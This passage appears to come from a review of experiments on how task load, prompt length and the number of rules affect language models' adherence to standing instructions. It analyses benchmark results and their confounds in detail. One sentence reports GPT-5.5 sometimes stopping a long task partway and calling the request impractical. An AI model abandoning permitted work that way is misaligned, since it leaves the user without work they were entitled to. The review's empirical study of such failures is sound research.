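Accuracy on word problems fell by 34 points when the statements of different problems were mixed together, although each statement kept a label showing which problem it belonged to. This is the cleanest result, because the shuffled and unshuffled prompts contain the same statements and have the same length, so length can't explain the drop. In the published examples the steps only add and subtract, so their order doesn't affect the answer. The drop resembles the split-attention effect in students.

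Adding more problems to the prompt also lowered accuracy. On word problems, it fell from 89.3% with no other problem present to 75.3% with 49 others, but the added problems also made the prompt much longer. Comparing similar with dissimilar distractors avoids this difficulty because the number of problems stays fixed. Similar distractors lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% on word problems and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but accuracy on chains rose from 93.8% to 97.8%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lack of harm on chains to the invented names, which already identify which chain the question is about. Similar material seems to lower accuracy when it contains a competing answer, but not when the question rules it out.

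The results for inferred elements are harder to interpret. Replacing one substance's name with "the latter" lowered the score on chains from 91.3% to 54.4%, but working out what "the latter" means is an extra reasoning step. In the analogies, the researchers hid all but one of the example answers, which left the model with less evidence. Under cognitive load theory, some of this added difficulty would count as intrinsic load.

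The secondary tasks lowered scores less than shuffling did. Remembering three words lowered scores by 6.5 points on analogies and 1.3 on chains, but left the average score on word problems unchanged. Element interactivity is a likely reason for the difference. To infer a rule from examples, the model has to compare several pairs and find what they share, while the other problems in the prompt supply examples of different rules. In a word problem, it can take the steps one at a time and keep a single running total, which leaves more capacity for remembering the three words.

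The data support that explanation only loosely. Accuracy on analogies fell almost as much with multiplication as with the memory task, and it started much lower, so analogies may just be easier to disrupt. The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen3-4B lost 15.5 points on analogies when it had to remember the words, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.5. Word problems appear unaffected only because Llama3.1-8B improved from 58.5% to 73.0% with the memory task. The other four models lost 3.4 points on average.

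Analogies matter to operators even when they use invented codes, because solving them means inferring a rule from examples, which is a form of in-context learning. A customer-service agent does much the same when it infers from a dozen old tickets how the company treats late credits.

Larger models showed the same pattern on real documents. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on questions about contracts and scientific papers, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference answer. When the model also had to answer questions about the other papers in the prompt, GPT-5's score fell from 42.3 to 29.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 29.9 to 22.0. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

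Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of distracting text from that of prompt length, using questions that require several facts from different documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly with only relevant text, 82% when neutral filler lengthened the prompt, and 72% when passages from unrelated documents made up 80% of it. The margins of error for the last two figures overlap. Three of the other four models answered nothing correctly in any condition, and GPT-4o often ran out of room before giving its answer, so the result comes from only one model.

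### Scores for load inside the model

Accuracy alone can't show why a prompt was hard, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of load in the model's internal activity. Their Extraneous Load Score combines 30 measurements taken while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. These include how strongly the model's internal units respond and how much its representation of the text changes between successive layers. The researchers trained a small classifier on pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same problem in an easier and a harder way.

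The researchers then tested the classifier on new problems, measuring how often it scored a high-load prompt above a low-load one. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 92% or more for four of the five features and 70.5% for inferred elements.

Earlier studies used simpler stand-ins for load. Besides attention entropy, Shang and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. As instructions became more detailed, perplexity fell from 120.5 to 85.4 on hard questions and rose from 3.37 to 3.45 on easy ones. They compare the rise to the redundancy effect in students, but it is tiny. An operator also couldn't use this measure to monitor an agent, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) applies the theory more practically, to manage how many tokens a model uses on a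 problem.

Gupta and colleagues compared their score with two measures of the model's uncertainty about the words it produces. Both averaged about 56%, barely better than guessing. This result casts doubt on perplexity-like measures, but the value of attention entropy is still unknown because they didn't include it in the comparison.

The two approaches also respond differently to difficulty. Gupta and colleagues wrote pairs of word problems that differed only in the arithmetic, so that "gives away 63 stickers" became "gives away 7 boxes of 9 stickers each". The harder versions lowered accuracy by 16.9 points but changed the Extraneous Load Score by only 6% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts. Attention entropy rose with difficulty in Shang and colleagues' experiment, so it can't distinguish a hard problem from a badly presented one.

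A high score may still show only that the classifier recognises a type of prompt. A classifier trained on prompts with and without a secondary task can succeed by detecting the secondary task, even if that task doesn't burden the model. When Gupta and colleagues left secondary tasks out of the training data, the score ranked those prompts correctly 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It did no better with inferred elements.

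In the human theory, as Kirschner and colleagues describe it, intrinsic and extraneous load add up within one working memory. If models worked the same way, as the shared-capacity hypothesis proposes, one might expect different kinds of load to leave a common trace, but the score showed no trace common to all five features.

### Two tasks at once

Shared capacity is easier to test by giving a model two jobs and measuring its performance on both. *REST* (Zhao, He and Wu, 2025) gave 34 reasoning models several problems in one prompt. Accuracy fell substantially, even for DeepSeek-R1, which solves 97% of one of the mathematics benchmarks when given the questions one at a time. However, combining problems also lengthens the prompt and the answer, which could explain the losses.

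Dai and Fan (2026) controlled for length in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They asked models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. A model's counting capacity is the longest row that it usually counts exactly. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

They then gave two models another task before the row of letters and repeated each test five times. As controls, they used prompts of the same length that required little work, such as a grid of digits with the answer printed beside it. With the controls, counting capacity stayed between 90% and 103% of its normal level. Following a long chain of pointers, where each entry gives the location of the next, reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67%. Applying a recolouring rule to a grid reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but the control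 grid reduced it to 91%, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

So one task in one model clearly used up more counting capacity than its length would explain. Dai and Fan call the evidence limited and say it can't distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference. Their repeated tests also show the risk of relying on single runs. In single runs, a simpler rule about a row of digits seemed to cut counting capacity by 36% in one model and 28% in the other, but over five runs neither effect exceeded that of the controls.

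Load can also worsen performance on the other task. With the recolouring rule, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 89% of its counting capacity but gave the right grid only 65% of the time. An agent might similarly stay within its refund limit but get the refund wrong. An experimenter who scored only the limit would conclude that the load had no effect.

### What a decisive test needs

These studies all measure whether models get tasks right, not whether they follow a standing rule. A model can get a task wrong and still follow its operator's instructions. CogLoadBench also repeats the question at the end of the prompt, so the relevant instruction is always next to the answer. An operator's rule is near the beginning and usually isn't repeated. Mittal did measure adherence under a second task, but didn't hold length fixed.

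A decisive test would change the difficulty but keep the length fixed, as in the sticker problems. In the refund example, a credit of $63 could become seven monthly credits of $9, with a few neutral words added to the easy version to match the length. The correct refund would be $140 in both versions, so the limit would apply equally often. Hard problems also tend to produce longer reasoning and more tool calls, which separate the rule from the refund just as a long manual does. The experimenter should limit both or at least compare sessions of similar length.

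The rule belongs in the system message, where compaction is least likely to remove it, and neither the manual nor the customer should contradict it.

The experiment needs several levels of difficulty. The experimenter should choose them beforehand, to avoid the circular reasoning that has troubled cognitive load theory, and then check them against how often the agent calculates the refund correctly. The hardest level must still be solvable, unlike Gupta and colleagues' difficult analogies, which brought accuracy down to 0.8%.

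The test also needs a separate question about the rule, to distinguish an agent that can't recall the limit from one that recalls it and pays anyway. The brain-imaging study *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* asked people to recall their rules before and after every run and excluded two who couldn't. The experimenter can question a model in a copy of the conversation made just before the refund, much as Kruthof did with side conversations, so that the question doesn't remind the agent of the rule in the original session.

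Finally, the test has to be large. If adherence is 98% on the easy version and 95% on the hard one, an experimenter needs about 600 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

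## Experiments that add a second task

Mittal's experiment measures displacement directly. Its rules come from IFEval, a public set of prompts that each ask for a piece of writing and include a format rule that a program can check. Mittal chose six prompts for each of 15 kinds of rule, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas, including exactly three bullet points or ending with a given phrase.

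Mittal added a second task to each of these 90 prompts, introduced by the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a set of one, three or five school arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. The study tested three models and covers more than 8,000 prompts in total, including a version with reminders.

This table shows adherence, in per cent:

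| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Every added task lowered adherence in every model, by between 1 and 20 points. But only ten of the 18 drops are statistically significant at the 5% threshold, and only five remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. Mittal also used the same 90 prompts in all three runs and pooled the answers, so one difficult prompt may count as three failures. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of similar tests, cites an analysis in which accounting for related questions made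 standard errors up to three times as large.

Adherence did not always fall as the number of arithmetic problems rose. DeepSeek and Llama followed the rules more often with three problems than with one, and only o4-mini declined steadily. Mittal takes this as a sign that the number of problems is a poor measure of load, but sampling may be a simpler explanation. Each run used 270 arithmetic problems, enough for 90 single problems, 30 sets of three and 18 sets of five, and the published margins of error fit those numbers. If those were the sample sizes, the sets of three tested only a third of the 90 rule prompts and the sets of five only a fifth, so an easier or harder selection of rules could have changed the score regardless of load. DeepSeek's 84.4% has a margin of error from 77% to 91%, which overlaps the range for a single problem.

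The drop in adherence depended heavily on the kind of rule. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's adherence fell by 50 points for rules about the exact ending of the answer and by 44 points for rules about bullet points. Llama's fell by 50 points when the whole answer had to be in JSON, a structured data format. Adherence to prohibitions fell little. No model used forbidden words more often, and adherence to the ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and not at all in the other two models.

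Mittal attributes the contrast to when each rule applies. A ban on commas is relevant at every word the model writes, while a rule about the ending applies only after hundreds of words of other material. This explanation fits the missing-cue hypothesis, but it doesn't account for the rule to write in capitals, which is also relevant at every word and which models followed 17 to 22 points less often. Some prohibitions may also be easy to keep by accident, because a model rarely needs a forbidden word to solve an arithmetic problem. Prohibitions do fail in long sessions. Each kind of rule was tested with six prompts, so one prompt that goes from success to failure in every run lowers adherence by 17 points, and the 50-point drops amount to about three prompts each.

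### Where the rules were meant to apply

One of the prompts asks for a strange rap song about Alexander the Great and says to finish the song with "Peace!" and add no words after it. The extra task, summarising a news article, follows. o4-mini wrote the song, ended it with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. The program marked this as a broken rule because the whole response didn't end with "Peace!", though many people would have done the same as o4-mini.

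Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model did the extra task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 169 of them, which make up four of the five categories of failure, the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in another. For example, one response put quotation marks around a speech but not around the trivia answer below it. Another gave three dog names as bullet points, then set out its arithmetic in four more.

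Some of these are clear failures. One prompt said not to use commas "in your response", and DeepSeek avoided them in the sentence it had to rewrite but used two in the sum that followed. Others are failures only if a rule about the song, the speech or the list of names also covers everything after it. Adding a task therefore changes what the rule means as well as how much work the model has to do. The categories don't show how many of the 169 answers are misreadings of this kind rather than neglect, and Mittal didn't ask the models to restate the rules.

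A smaller test in the same paper gives some idea of how much this matters. In that test, Mittal listed the rule as a separate item alongside a neutral topic, such as the history of bridges. With a single rule and no reminder, adding three arithmetic problems lowered adherence from 100% to 94% for o4-mini and 80% for DeepSeek, while Llama stayed at 100%. Each condition had only about ten prompts, and the test left out the rules about exact endings and JSON, for which adherence had fallen most. In the main experiment, the version with reminders brought adherence to 90% or more, but it also stated the rule separately and dropped the original piece of writing, which removed much of the ambiguity.

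Response length is a further problem. The average response grew from 538 tokens with no extra task to 624 with one arithmetic problem and 1,150 with five. Mittal capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and for o4-mini this limit included the reasoning it wrote before answering. A response cut off at the limit can't end with the required phrase, even if the model would have added it.

Kutomanov raises two objections to all tests of this kind. First, the rules differ in difficulty even when tested one at a time, so the result depends on which rules the experimenter picks. Second, IFEval has been public since 2023, so its prompts may be in the training data of later models. Mittal used those prompts word for word. A model trained on them could do unusually well without an extra task and lose that advantage once the prompt changed.

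For an operator, the experiment's most important limitation is that all the rules were in the user's message, next to the work they governed. The system prompt contained only a general request to follow instructions carefully. The experiment shows that adding a task to a prompt lowers adherence to the format rules in that prompt, but not that it would also lower adherence to a refund limit in a system prompt.

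### Whether rules also harm the task

Mittal reports that o4-mini solved 93.3% of arithmetic problems when it had one problem and no format rule, and scored 26.7% when it had three problems and a rule. Mittal's abstract attributes this drop to the rule, but the paper gives no score for three problems without a rule, so the drop combines the effect of the rule with that of the two extra problems.

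The fair comparison is between single problems with and without a rule. With the rule, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. The 26.7% figure is also odd because o4-mini scored 53.7% with five problems. The scoring method may partly explain this. The program took the last number in the response as the answer, so it would record an arithmetic error if the response ended with a postscript containing a number or stopped early.

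Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ran a better test of whether rules make a model worse at a task. They took problems that a model had already solved and identified features of each correct answer, such as its length, its method or a word it used. They then gave the model each problem again, with five of these features written as rules. The first answer already followed these rules, so they are compatible with a correct solution.

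Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required it to combine several facts. Most of the other models lost more. Part of the loss is unrelated to what the rules required, since a model may fail a problem on a second attempt anyway, and adding rules lengthened the prompt. Qi and colleagues checked this by rewording the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with rules. Qwen3-32B kept 95.5% of its performance on the reworded problems and 91.3% on the problems with rules, so about 4 points of its loss came from the rules. The task and the rules do seem to interfere with each other, but in strong models the interference is much smaller than a fall from 93% to 27%.

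### Harder questions under the same rules

Making a single question harder, instead of adding a second task, can avoid confusion about where a rule applies. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attached checkable rules to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Across 23 open reasoning models, average adherence to the rules was clearly highest on the primary-school problems.

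*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested rules about the reasoning a model writes before its answer, such as "reason in Chinese" or "use no commas". The researchers assigned six kinds of rule at random to 300 questions from five collections, so easy and hard questions had the same mix of rules. The six models obeyed these rules 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same rules applied to the final answer. Every model obeyed the rules for its reasoning more often on the collections where it got more questions right. The correlation was 0.863 for Qwen3-235B, but it was calculated from only five collections.

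These results seem to support the shared-capacity hypothesis, but harder questions also led to longer reasoning, which can lower adherence by itself. Fu and colleagues found that adherence fell as the reasoning got longer, and that forcing a model to reason more briefly raised adherence but lowered accuracy. Their results would look much the same if longer reasoning lowered adherence and difficulty had no effect of its own.

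### Reminders nobody asked for

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one comparison in which length plays almost no part. In a typical test, a user on the way to a lesson mentions that the cello is in the taxi's trunk. The conversation moves on to other things, and then the user says that the taxi has arrived. The model should point out that the cello is still in the trunk. The paper calls the early remark the constraint and the later one the trigger. Other constraints are a deadline, a household rule, unfinished work, or a security check that a programmer has switched off for testing.

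The constraints come from the user, but the instruction to act on them is in the system prompt. In most of the tests, this instruction tells the model to watch for things the user might forget and mention them at the right time. It is therefore a standing rule of the kind that matters to an operator, though vaguer than a refund limit.

The tests come in three versions. In the clean version, the final message contains only the trigger. In the overloaded version, Zhang and colleagues left the trigger word for word as it was and added a simple request, such as a recommendation for a Thai restaurant. In a third version, the problem has already gone away (the driver, say, has reminded the user about the cello), so the model should keep quiet. The table shows how often models did the right thing in each, in per cent:

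| Model | Reminder after a clean trigger | Reminder after an overloaded trigger | Silence when the problem has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 13.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 68.7 | 35.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
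| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 96.7 | 87.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

GPT-4o's score fell 41 points when the final message contained a second request, and GPT-5.2's fell 7 at its highest reasoning effort. The second request added fewer than 30 tokens to a conversation of about 2,500, so length can't explain the drop. GPT-4o also graded the responses, but it agreed with two of the researchers on more than 93% of a sample of 104, so grading errors are far too small to account for a 41-point drop.

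Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because the added requests are easy. A user who says only "I've arrived" hasn't asked for anything, and a reminder is one of the few useful things a model can say. Once the user also asks for a restaurant, the model can give a complete reply without using the earlier instruction. The drop seems to come from having another request to answer, though Zhang and colleagues didn't compare easy requests with hard ones. The request also comes after the trigger in the message, so its position may contribute.

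At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 stayed silent in only 43.9% of the cases where the problem had gone away, so it gave an unnecessary reminder in more than half of them. GPT-4o gave an unnecessary reminder in 17%. A model that reminds people of everything will do well in the first two columns, so part of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from giving too many reminders. Telling GPT-4o to be more vigilant similarly increased both correct reminders and false alarms.

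The false alarms also make the effect of overload harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version in which the problem had gone away and the user added a request. GPT-4o may therefore have become worse at noticing when a reminder was due, or less inclined to give reminders in general. An operator would want to know which, because a refund agent that asks for approval less often for refunds of every size has a different fault from one that can no longer tell a $40 refund from a $140 one.

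Some of the tests resemble the refund limit. In one, the user says, "I must not place any single takeout order that costs more than 50 dollars", and later asks for an $85 sushi platter. On rules like this one, GPT-4.1 raised the problem 96.2% of the time after a clean trigger and 64.7% after an overloaded one. When the user had also explicitly asked for a warning, the rates were 99.2% and 87.2%. Adding a request as trivial as a recipe for boiling pasta therefore lowered the rate by 12 points, even though the user had asked for a warning and the order included a price above the limit.

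### Recall without action

Zhang and colleagues also asked models directly about the constraint, using the same conversations. They added the question "Where did you put the laptop charger?" instead of waiting for the model to mention a laptop charger left by a projector. They then lengthened the conversations to as many as 100,000 tokens by inserting unrelated dialogue before the trigger.

GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time at every length. It gave the reminder more than 90% of the time when the conversation contained only the constraint and the trigger, but less than 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. For the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, the reminder rate fell from 96% to 44%. The information was still in the context and the models could find it, so deletion and failed recall don't explain the missing reminders.

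This is the machine counterpart of goal neglect, but the two tests differ in wording as well as in whether the model has to act. A question about the laptop charger names the charger, while the trigger usually names nothing from the constraint. In the tests about misplaced objects, deadlines and interrupted work, at least 94% of the triggers shared no content words with the constraint. Only 5% of the triggers for household rules shared none, since an order for takeout will usually mention takeout. On these rules, GPT-4o still gave the reminder about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens.

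That contrast is good evidence for the missing-cue hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive. A broken spending rule is also a more obvious problem than a forgotten cello, and the household rules differ from the other constraints in several ways. A better test would write two triggers for the same constraint, one that repeats its words and one that doesn't. On this evidence, the refund limit would be one of the rules an agent is less likely to neglect in a long session, because the refund request contains a cue for it.

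### A competition problem before the trigger

In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues put a hard mathematics problem between the constraint and the trigger. They combined 100 constraints with the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition and ran the resulting 3,000 conversations on the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. The model's full reasoning about the problem stayed in the context.

The more the model had written about a problem, the less often it gave the reminder afterwards. The rate fell from about 76% after problems that took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning to about 40% after those that took around 50,000. Across the 30 problems, the correlation between the reminder rate and the logarithm of the average reasoning length was −0.91.

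To separate difficulty from length, Zhang and colleagues looked only at conversations with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 conversations where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it had failed. This 9.3-point gap is about half the 19.7-point gap across all lengths. They conclude that failed attempts leave the model with less spare capacity, and that the reminder rate measures something the token count does not.

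Few other experiments come this close to testing the shared-capacity hypothesis at a fixed length. The remaining gap of 9.3 points is still weak evidence, though Zhang and colleagues call it statistically robust. Their percentages correspond to 128 reminders out of 272 and 54 out of 143, and a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 19 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because the test treats the 415 conversations as independent when they share the same 30 problems and 100 constraints.

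The band of lengths is also wide. On the overall trend, the reminder rate drops by 36 points between 3,000 and 50,000 tokens. If the drop is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens accounts for about 6.5 points of it:

36 × ln(50 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 3) ≈ 6.5

If the failed attempts in the band were mostly longer than the successful ones, length could still explain a good part of the 9.3 points. Comparing attempts of nearly equal length would settle this.

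Failure is also an imperfect measure of how demanding a problem was, because a model can solve a very hard problem or make a careless slip on an easier one. Zhang and colleagues sorted the conversations by outcome, so whatever made an attempt fail might also have made the model miss the reminder. A failed attempt may also be full of abandoned approaches and contradictions that make the context more confusing. The most informative comparison would be between solved and failed attempts at the same problem, though their text would still differ.

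A more basic problem with the idea of spare capacity here is that the model has finished the mathematics by the time the trigger arrives. A language model doesn't tire as a person might after an hour on a competition problem. All that remains of the problem is the text of the reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues had to modify the software to keep that text in the context. Any effect on the later reminder must therefore come from what the text contains, which would make it closer to the presentation hypothesis than to the shared-capacity one. To test capacity in the stricter sense, the model would have to notice the trigger while still working on the problem.

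The model solved 88.8% of the math problems with a constraint in the context and 90.7% without one, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Smith found that holding an intention slowed people down at their main task, but this model showed no clear drop in accuracy.

### A week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a test in which people move through imaginary days and try to remember their errands. An agent goes through seven days in 80 steps. At each step, it chooses one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and decides whether any of its 81 errands is due. It might have to take asthma medication at 21:00 or book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear in the story, but the agent sees others only if it decides to check the clock, its email or another source.

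The main score combines the share of due errands that the agent carried out with the share of its actions that were actually due. Working alone, with no reminders or notes, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9%, GPT-5.4 72.5% and the small model Qwen3-8B 42.0%. The best of the eight set-ups let the agent schedule its own prompts to check for changes, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. (The paper's abstract credits a GPT-5.4 agent with 65.1%, but in the results this is the average of all eight models in that set-up.)

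The agents most often missed errands whose cue they had to look for. In the same set-up, they carried out 54.7% of the errands that required them to check the clock and 10.0% of those that required them to check another source. They failed more because they didn't think to look than because they were busy. An agent can break a rule such as "stop all refunds if the fraud team posts an alert" in the same way, by never opening the page with the alerts.

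Liu and Gabriel didn't vary how demanding the everyday activities were, and choosing between coffee and toast takes little effort. Their benchmark therefore measures how well agents carry out delayed intentions, but not whether a harder task would make them worse at it. All the models also went through the same simulated week, so a few unusual errands could affect the ranking.

Two later papers study better memory systems, but neither repeats the comparison between a light and a heavy task. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) tested a method for retrieving old intentions on 175 synthetic tasks of its own, because the TriggerBench data wasn't yet public. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that stores its pending intentions acts on them more reliably, with few needless interruptions. The results on load still come mainly from models released in 2024 and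 2025. Newer models may be less affected by load, as GPT-5.2 was compared with GPT-4o, but a repeat of the comparison would also need to count false alarms to show that they had become better at judging when a rule applies.

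## Experiments that increase the number of rules

The rule-count hypothesis predicts that a model obeys each rule less often as an operator adds more. Many benchmarks instead report the share of answers that obey every rule. That share falls as the number of rules grows, even if the model gets no worse at following any single rule.

Suppose an agent obeys each rule 98% of the time, however many rules its prompt contains, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. With 10 rules, it obeys all of them in about 82% of its answers (0.98¹⁰). With 80 rules, it does so in about 20% (0.98⁸⁰). The rate of perfect answers falls this far even though the rules don't interfere with one another, but an operator who saw the drop might conclude that they do.

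Both effects appear in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which tested up to ten compatible rules at a time. According to figures in Kutomanov's review, GPT-4o obeyed a single rule 94% of the time. With ten rules, it obeyed each one 85% of the time and all ten in 21% of its answers. If adherence to each rule had stayed at 94%, compounding would have reduced the share of answers that obeyed all ten to 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. At 85%, the expected share is 20%, close to the observed 21%. Only the fall in per-rule adherence from 94% to 85% is evidence for the rule-count hypothesis.

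### Hundreds of required words

The longest lists come from IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, with a separate instruction for each word. This table shows the percentage of the words that five of the models included:

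| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 500 required words, at 68.9%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 declined steadily. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell fast and then levelled off at a low score.

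We may learn little about rules from the third shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku's percentages work out to about 43 words from a list of 100, 42 from a list of 250 and 43 from a list of 500. It also took between 10 and 12 seconds each time, so its reports were probably about equally long. It seems to have written a report of its usual length and used as many of the words as fitted. By contrast, o3 tried to use all 500 words in about 1,500 tokens, and its reports became less coherent. An operator's rules, such as a refund limit, seldom take up room in the reply the way these words do.

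Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared the error rate in the last third of the list with the rate in the first third. In short lists, the order hardly mattered. The advantage of early instructions peaked in lists of around 150 to 200 words and then shrank. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, missed late words 3.4 times as often as early ones in a list of 100, but only 1.6 times as often in a list of 500. The ratio shrinks partly because error rates can't exceed 100%. A model that misses 70% of the early words can miss the late ones at most 1.43 times as often.

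These limits are already out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reproduced the old curves on three of the original models. The 2026 models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000. Some failures on these longer lists were of a new kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output for reasoning and wrote no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the request was impractical.

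### Up to 160 rules in a system prompt

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used more varied rules and put them where an operator would. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Half the time the rules were in the system prompt, and half the time they came in the user's message, just before the essay topic. Eliav scored 4,800 essays in total, 160 for each model at each number of rules. The table shows the percentage that broke no rule:

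| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Only four of the 800 essays written under 80 rules were perfect, and none were at 120 or 160.

Compounding explains only part of this decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 breaks each rule independently of the others, its 93.8% rate of perfect essays with ten rules means that it obeys each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would be perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80, but the actual figures were 24% and zero.

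Harder rules don't explain the gap either. Every prompt included the same five rules, which set a word-count range, a first word, a closing sentence and a number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The rest named words to include or avoid, which Eliav considers easier, so the average rule became easier as the list grew. When Eliav scored only the five fixed rules, perfect scores still disappeared by about 80 rules. Compounding can't explain this, because the number of scored rules stayed at five. But the added rules may have made the fixed ones harder to follow, since the model had to fit dozens of required words into an essay of limited length.

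Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, the move raised adherence per rule by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. Eliav treats four of these differences as reliable, but a gap of 1.8 points could only count as reliable if the 160 checks on each essay were independent, which they aren't. The conversations were also short, so the rules were close to the essay in both positions. The two positions would be much further apart for an agent that works through dozens of tool results.

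### Rules that make one another harder

As Eliav's word limit illustrates, rules about the same text constrain one another. A longer list can therefore make the job itself harder, and in the extreme case no answer can satisfy every rule.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 rules at random. They did not remove contradictions, reasoning that real prompts aren't screened for them either. Adherence per rule was about 96% with one rule. With 20 rules, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

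Their pool had 22 rules, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs were impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 rules contains any given pair 82% of the time, so the average prompt of that size had about 12 impossible pairs. One rule, which required the answer to be in JSON format, was incompatible with nine others. In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini chose JSON and so broke four of the others. Its 20% may therefore depend a good deal on which of two conflicting rules it follows. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) similarly concluded in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that conflict and tension between rules were an important reason why compliance declined as the number of rules rose to ten.

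Vasileva (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Each of 15 models was given between one and 12 rules drawn from 36 kinds, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a letter or making every sentence longer than the last. A program rejected combinations that no text could satisfy. Vasileva also checked that the rules in longer lists were no harder on their own than those in shorter lists.

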